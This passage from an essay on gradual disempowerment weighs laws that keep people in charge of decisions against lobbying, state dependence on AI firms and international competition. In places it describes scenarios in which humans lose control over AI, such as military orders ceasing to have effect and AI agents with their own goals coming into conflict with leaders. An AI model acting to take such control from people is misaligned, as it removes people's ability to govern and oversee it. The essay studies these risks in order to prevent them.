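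Replacing people with AI is also often beneficial. If an AI model finds tumours that radiologists miss, a ban on using it would kill patients. A limit on training would help a little by slowing the growth in the number of jobs AI can do, but employers could keep adopting existing models. A rule on adoption therefore has to name particular decisions or jobs.

Lawmakers have made early attempts to ban dismissals decided by AI alone. The European Union's 2024 directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to end the contract or close the account of a platform worker, such as a delivery rider. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

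An employer can try to satisfy such a law by having someone approve whatever the system recommends. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court refused to accept this from Uber, because it saw little evidence that its staff had played more than a symbolic role in dismissing several drivers. Inspectors could check how much time managers spend on each decision. A manager who approved 400 dismissals in an eight-hour day spent at most 72 seconds on each, on average. A regulator could also plant some plainly wrong recommendations among the real ones and count how many the manager rejected.

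Even an attentive manager may exercise little human judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, argues that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient, they could win even when their work no longer expresses the values people would have expressed without AI.

The larger weakness of dismissal laws is that they regulate how people lose their jobs but not what replaces them. An employer could comply fully with the law by having a thoughtful person dismiss all 200 of its recruiters and giving their work to an AI model.

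A rule that reserves a decision for a qualified person does more. Since January 2025, a health insurer in California can refuse treatment as medically unnecessary only if a licensed physician or other competent health professional makes the decision. Insurers must therefore keep employing people who can make that judgment. Legislatures could apply the same rule to criminal sentencing, removing benefits and using lethal force. Government, apart from the military, is a good place to start because public bodies rarely have foreign competitors. Europe's postponed rules for high-risk AI are weaker, since they require a person who can overrule the system but don't require a person to make the decision.

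The regulator could also require important agencies to work without AI for a week each year, much as hospitals practise for power cuts. A benefits office that failed the exercise would learn that it had become dependent on AI, and would still have time to hire staff. The exercise would be expensive and might have to start with a single department, but it would provide some of the evidence that is missing in the early stage.

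Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that require human oversight, limit AI autonomy or tax AI revenue to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more value is lost to a rule, the more firms gain by evading it. Countries without such rules might also become the most powerful, even though their people would have the least influence. These problems are a reason to reserve for humans only the few decisions that keep people able to govern, and to let AI take over most other work.

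### When the regulator depends on the industry

The regulator described so far is honest and well informed. Kulveit and colleagues would object that a real regulator belongs to a state that is changing. AI companies lobby that state, it needs their taxes, and its armed forces want their products.

Recent American chip policy somewhat supports the point about lobbying. Lau and colleagues write that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months. They also cite a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. When Huang resigned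 in November 2026 during a scandal, Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him, which it did 11 days later. That episode shows that a president can influence the company, but also that the government's interests have become closely tied to it.

Fiscal dependence has not gone nearly as far. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied more than four fifths of American federal revenue, and corporate income tax supplied about a tenth. The government's exposure is larger than the corporate figure suggests, because some of the individual income tax came from people who had made money on AI shares, but the United States is still in the early stage on revenue.

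*Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the units of text that AI models process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. It overstates the comparison with oil states by claiming that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, though most do lack the power to vote out their rulers. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a settled democracy before the industry began there and has remained one. Norway is an imperfect comparison because its citizens still work and pay taxes, but it suggests that institutions built before the money arrives can survive it.

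Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, explain why a government might keep serving people it does not need economically. Suppose a leader has $10 billion to spend on staying in power. A dictator who depends on 500 officers can give each of them $20 million. A leader who depends on 50 million voters can give each only $200, so it makes more sense to spend the money on roads or schools that everyone uses. The leader has this incentive because he needs their votes, even if they pay no taxes. Politicians court pensioners, for example, although most have stopped working.

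Goldstein and Salib also point out that voters can correct mistakes without understanding policy, as long as they notice that things are going badly and can remove the government. Gradual disempowerment could undermine both conditions. Things may appear to be going well, and an automated police force could help a government ignore an election. They respond that new technology may also make citizens more dangerous to their rulers, and that AI agents with their own goals may come into conflict with leaders. Neither possibility ensures that ordinary people would keep their influence.

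The November 2026 elections are better evidence, because they show what voters can still do. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress and six more governorships, and promised to investigate AI companies, Nvidia and the administration's chip policy. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. House members from both parties then formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to examine AI failures and inform Congress about them.

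The poll does not show what those voters wanted. Someone angry about electricity bills from a local data centre, someone afraid of losing control to AI and someone who supports faster development would all have given the same answer. It is also hard for voters to express a view on one issue in an election about many. Obstacles also come from outside the industry. Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority.

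AI interests spent heavily to influence the result. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. We can't tell from these early sums what either side had spent by November or how many votes it gained. But companies that disagree about regulation were paying to influence voters, which would have made little sense if votes no longer mattered.

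On balance, the American public still has considerable control, and the objection describes a danger more than a present condition. Money has more influence on details few people watch, such as the drafting of an exemption, than on a question that half the electorate cares about. The military argument is the hardest to answer. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that once a country's defence relies on AI, removing it would endanger national security, and a new majority in Congress cannot end the rivalry with China by passing a law.

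### Whether a state under pressure chooses at all

A government that gives way to all these pressures might say that it never made a choice. That claim is hard to judge, partly because it is unclear what it means for a government, as opposed to a minister, to choose anything. Christian List and Philip Pettit address this question in *Group Agency* (2011) with cases like the following. Three ministers vote on a rule that they all think is justified only if AI is eroding human control and the state can afford to act.

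| | Is control eroding? | Can the state afford the rule? | Adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minister | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second minister | Yes | No | No |
| Third minister | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each minister is consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for the rule and a different majority rejects the rule itself. If the government voted on the reasons and followed the result, it would adopt the rule although two of its three members opposed it. List and Pettit conclude that a group must organise how it forms its views to act coherently, and that its views can then differ from those of its members. They consider such a group fit to be held responsible if it faces a significant choice, can judge the options and has control over which one it takes. A government under heavy pressure can meet all these conditions, because pressure gives it more to lose by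 taking an option but does not remove its control over the choice.

Under their theory, a state might also count as an agent even though no human was deciding anything. In the late stage, AI models might judge the state's options and carry out the one they recommend, and the state could still hold consistent views and act on them. Preserving human control therefore requires that some person in the state be able to reject the models' recommendation.

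In 1980, Dennis Thompson described a related difficulty, which he called the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it can be hard to say who is responsible for the result. He argued for holding officials responsible for what each of them contributed, rather than blaming only the person at the top or the organisation as a whole. This works badly for gradual disempowerment if each contribution is as small as one caseworker's job. A legislature could give one official a larger role by requiring them to report each year whether people could still run the main public services. If that official kept quiet about a failure, the omission would be easy to identify and might matter a great deal.

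In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander describes restraint dilemmas in which competitors sacrifice one value after another unless a central authority stops them. In a passage reproduced in *Notes From Moloch*, he calls political disagreement about such authority "a tradeoff between discoordination and tyranny". But a state that enforces cooperation faces the same dilemma, because it competes with foreign societies, and he doubts that it could keep up with those that accept no such limits.

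How far this removes a state's choice depends on how quickly the state would fall behind. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 3% a year under a rule on adoption while the other grows by 5% without one. After ten years, the first is 34% larger than it was and 17.5% smaller than its rival. The rule has been costly, but the government clearly still has a choice. After thirty years, its economy is 44% smaller than its rival's, and if the rival turns its wealth into weapons, the government may no longer be able to keep the rule. But it would have had decades to find allies, protect its military separately or persuade the rival to adopt the rule.

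Officials often say "we had no choice" when they mean that the alternative's drawbacks were too great. One way to check is to ask whether they would have acted differently if the drawbacks had been smaller or the danger greater. If so, they were weighing their options, and other people can ask whether they weighed them well. The government in Critch's story still has a choice, though a terrible one, because it could fight, while Christiano's military leaders have none once their orders have no effect.

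Even those leaders may be responsible for reaching that position. A drunk driver who cannot brake in time is to blame because he chose to drive. The comparison holds only if governments could have known the risk while they could still act. Kulveit and colleagues published their argument in January 2025, so a government could not later claim that nobody had thought of it. It could still say that the evidence was weak, which is true for now.
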